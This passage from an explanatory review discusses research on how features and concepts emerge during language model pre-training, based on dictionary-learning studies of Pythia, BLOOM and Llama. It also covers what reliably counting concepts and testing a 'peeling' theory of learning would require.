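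Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 saved versions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Early in training, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other. Most features began to form only around step 1,000 of 143,000. Some then appeared abruptly and others grew gradually. Once formed, most were present in more than 60% of the saved versions.

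This persistence is similar to that in the concept theory, where a learned concept stays learned. There is also some sign that simpler features arise before more complex ones. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help to continue a repeated sequence, which relies on information about previous tokens, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. However, when the team had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when the features were strongest, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

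Other results fit the theory less well. In Pythia, Bayazit and colleagues found early features for particular word fragments, such as the "-ans" in "vans", and later ones for whole classes, such as plural nouns for people. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, they found that features for single languages later merged into shared ones, for example for words that introduce relative clauses. New features kept appearing long after accuracy on the grammar test had levelled off. The theory assumes that a model gradually learns concepts from a fixed list, but in these models the list itself seems to change as general features replace specific ones.

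A feature can also keep its role while its representation changes. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tracked features in two smaller Pythia models by comparing which tokens they respond to. The tokens that persistent features respond to were largely settled after 1,000 steps, but the directions that represent these features inside the network kept changing for much longer. About 50 features lasted through most of training. Removing them from the 410-million-parameter model raised its loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for a similar number of shorter-lived features with an equally broad role. In the 160-million-parameter model, the figures were 0.90 and 0.57, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

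Stecher and colleagues found far less persistence overall than Ge and colleagues did. In the smaller model, only 43% of the early features in the quarter that responded most broadly lasted to the end, and almost none in the narrowest quarter did. The difference may come from the methods. Ge and colleagues used one dictionary for all the saved versions, which makes it easier to find the same feature again. Stecher and colleagues trained a new dictionary for each version and then matched the features, so a feature could seem to disappear because the next dictionary divided the model's states differently.

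### What counting concepts would require

Dictionaries can differ even when they are made from a single finished model, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's random starting point. For one part of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features had only 30% of their features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's internal states, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

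Researchers choose the length of the dictionary, so it doesn't measure a model's capacity either. Ge and colleagues used up to 98,304 features for the model with 160 million parameters and 32,768 for the one with 6.9 billion. With Nayak and Varshney's 2024 constants, the smaller model would have room for 800 concepts and the larger one for 34,500. With the 2025 constants, the capacities would be 64,000 and 2.8 million. Researchers therefore can't use dictionary length to choose between the two sets of estimates.

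Sorting training examples by skill is difficult too, even when the skills are known. Chen and colleagues tried to recover the five skills in their chains of letters from the examples alone. Grouping the examples by how similar their representations were gave at most 39% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Grouping them by how their losses changed over ten training runs worked better, at 61%. With web text, the accuracy of such a grouping can't be checked this way because the correct grouping isn't known.

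A usable count of units would have to stay the same across different starting points and larger dictionaries. Removing a unit should also worsen predictions on the texts that involve it, but not on other texts. Researchers could then count the units in models of several sizes trained on the same text, to see whether the count grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They would also need to know which units each training text involves, not just the average number per text, because the peeling threshold depends heavily on how many texts involve only one unit.

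Even a reliable count would not show that models learn by peeling. To show that, researchers would have to change the training text. They could pick a unit, remove every passage in which it is the only unit the model hasn't yet learned, and keep the passages that combine it with other unknown units. If models learn by peeling, the model should never learn that unit, however often it occurs in the remaining text. This would be easiest to try with an artificial language like the one Lubana and colleagues built, because its designers know every link in advance.
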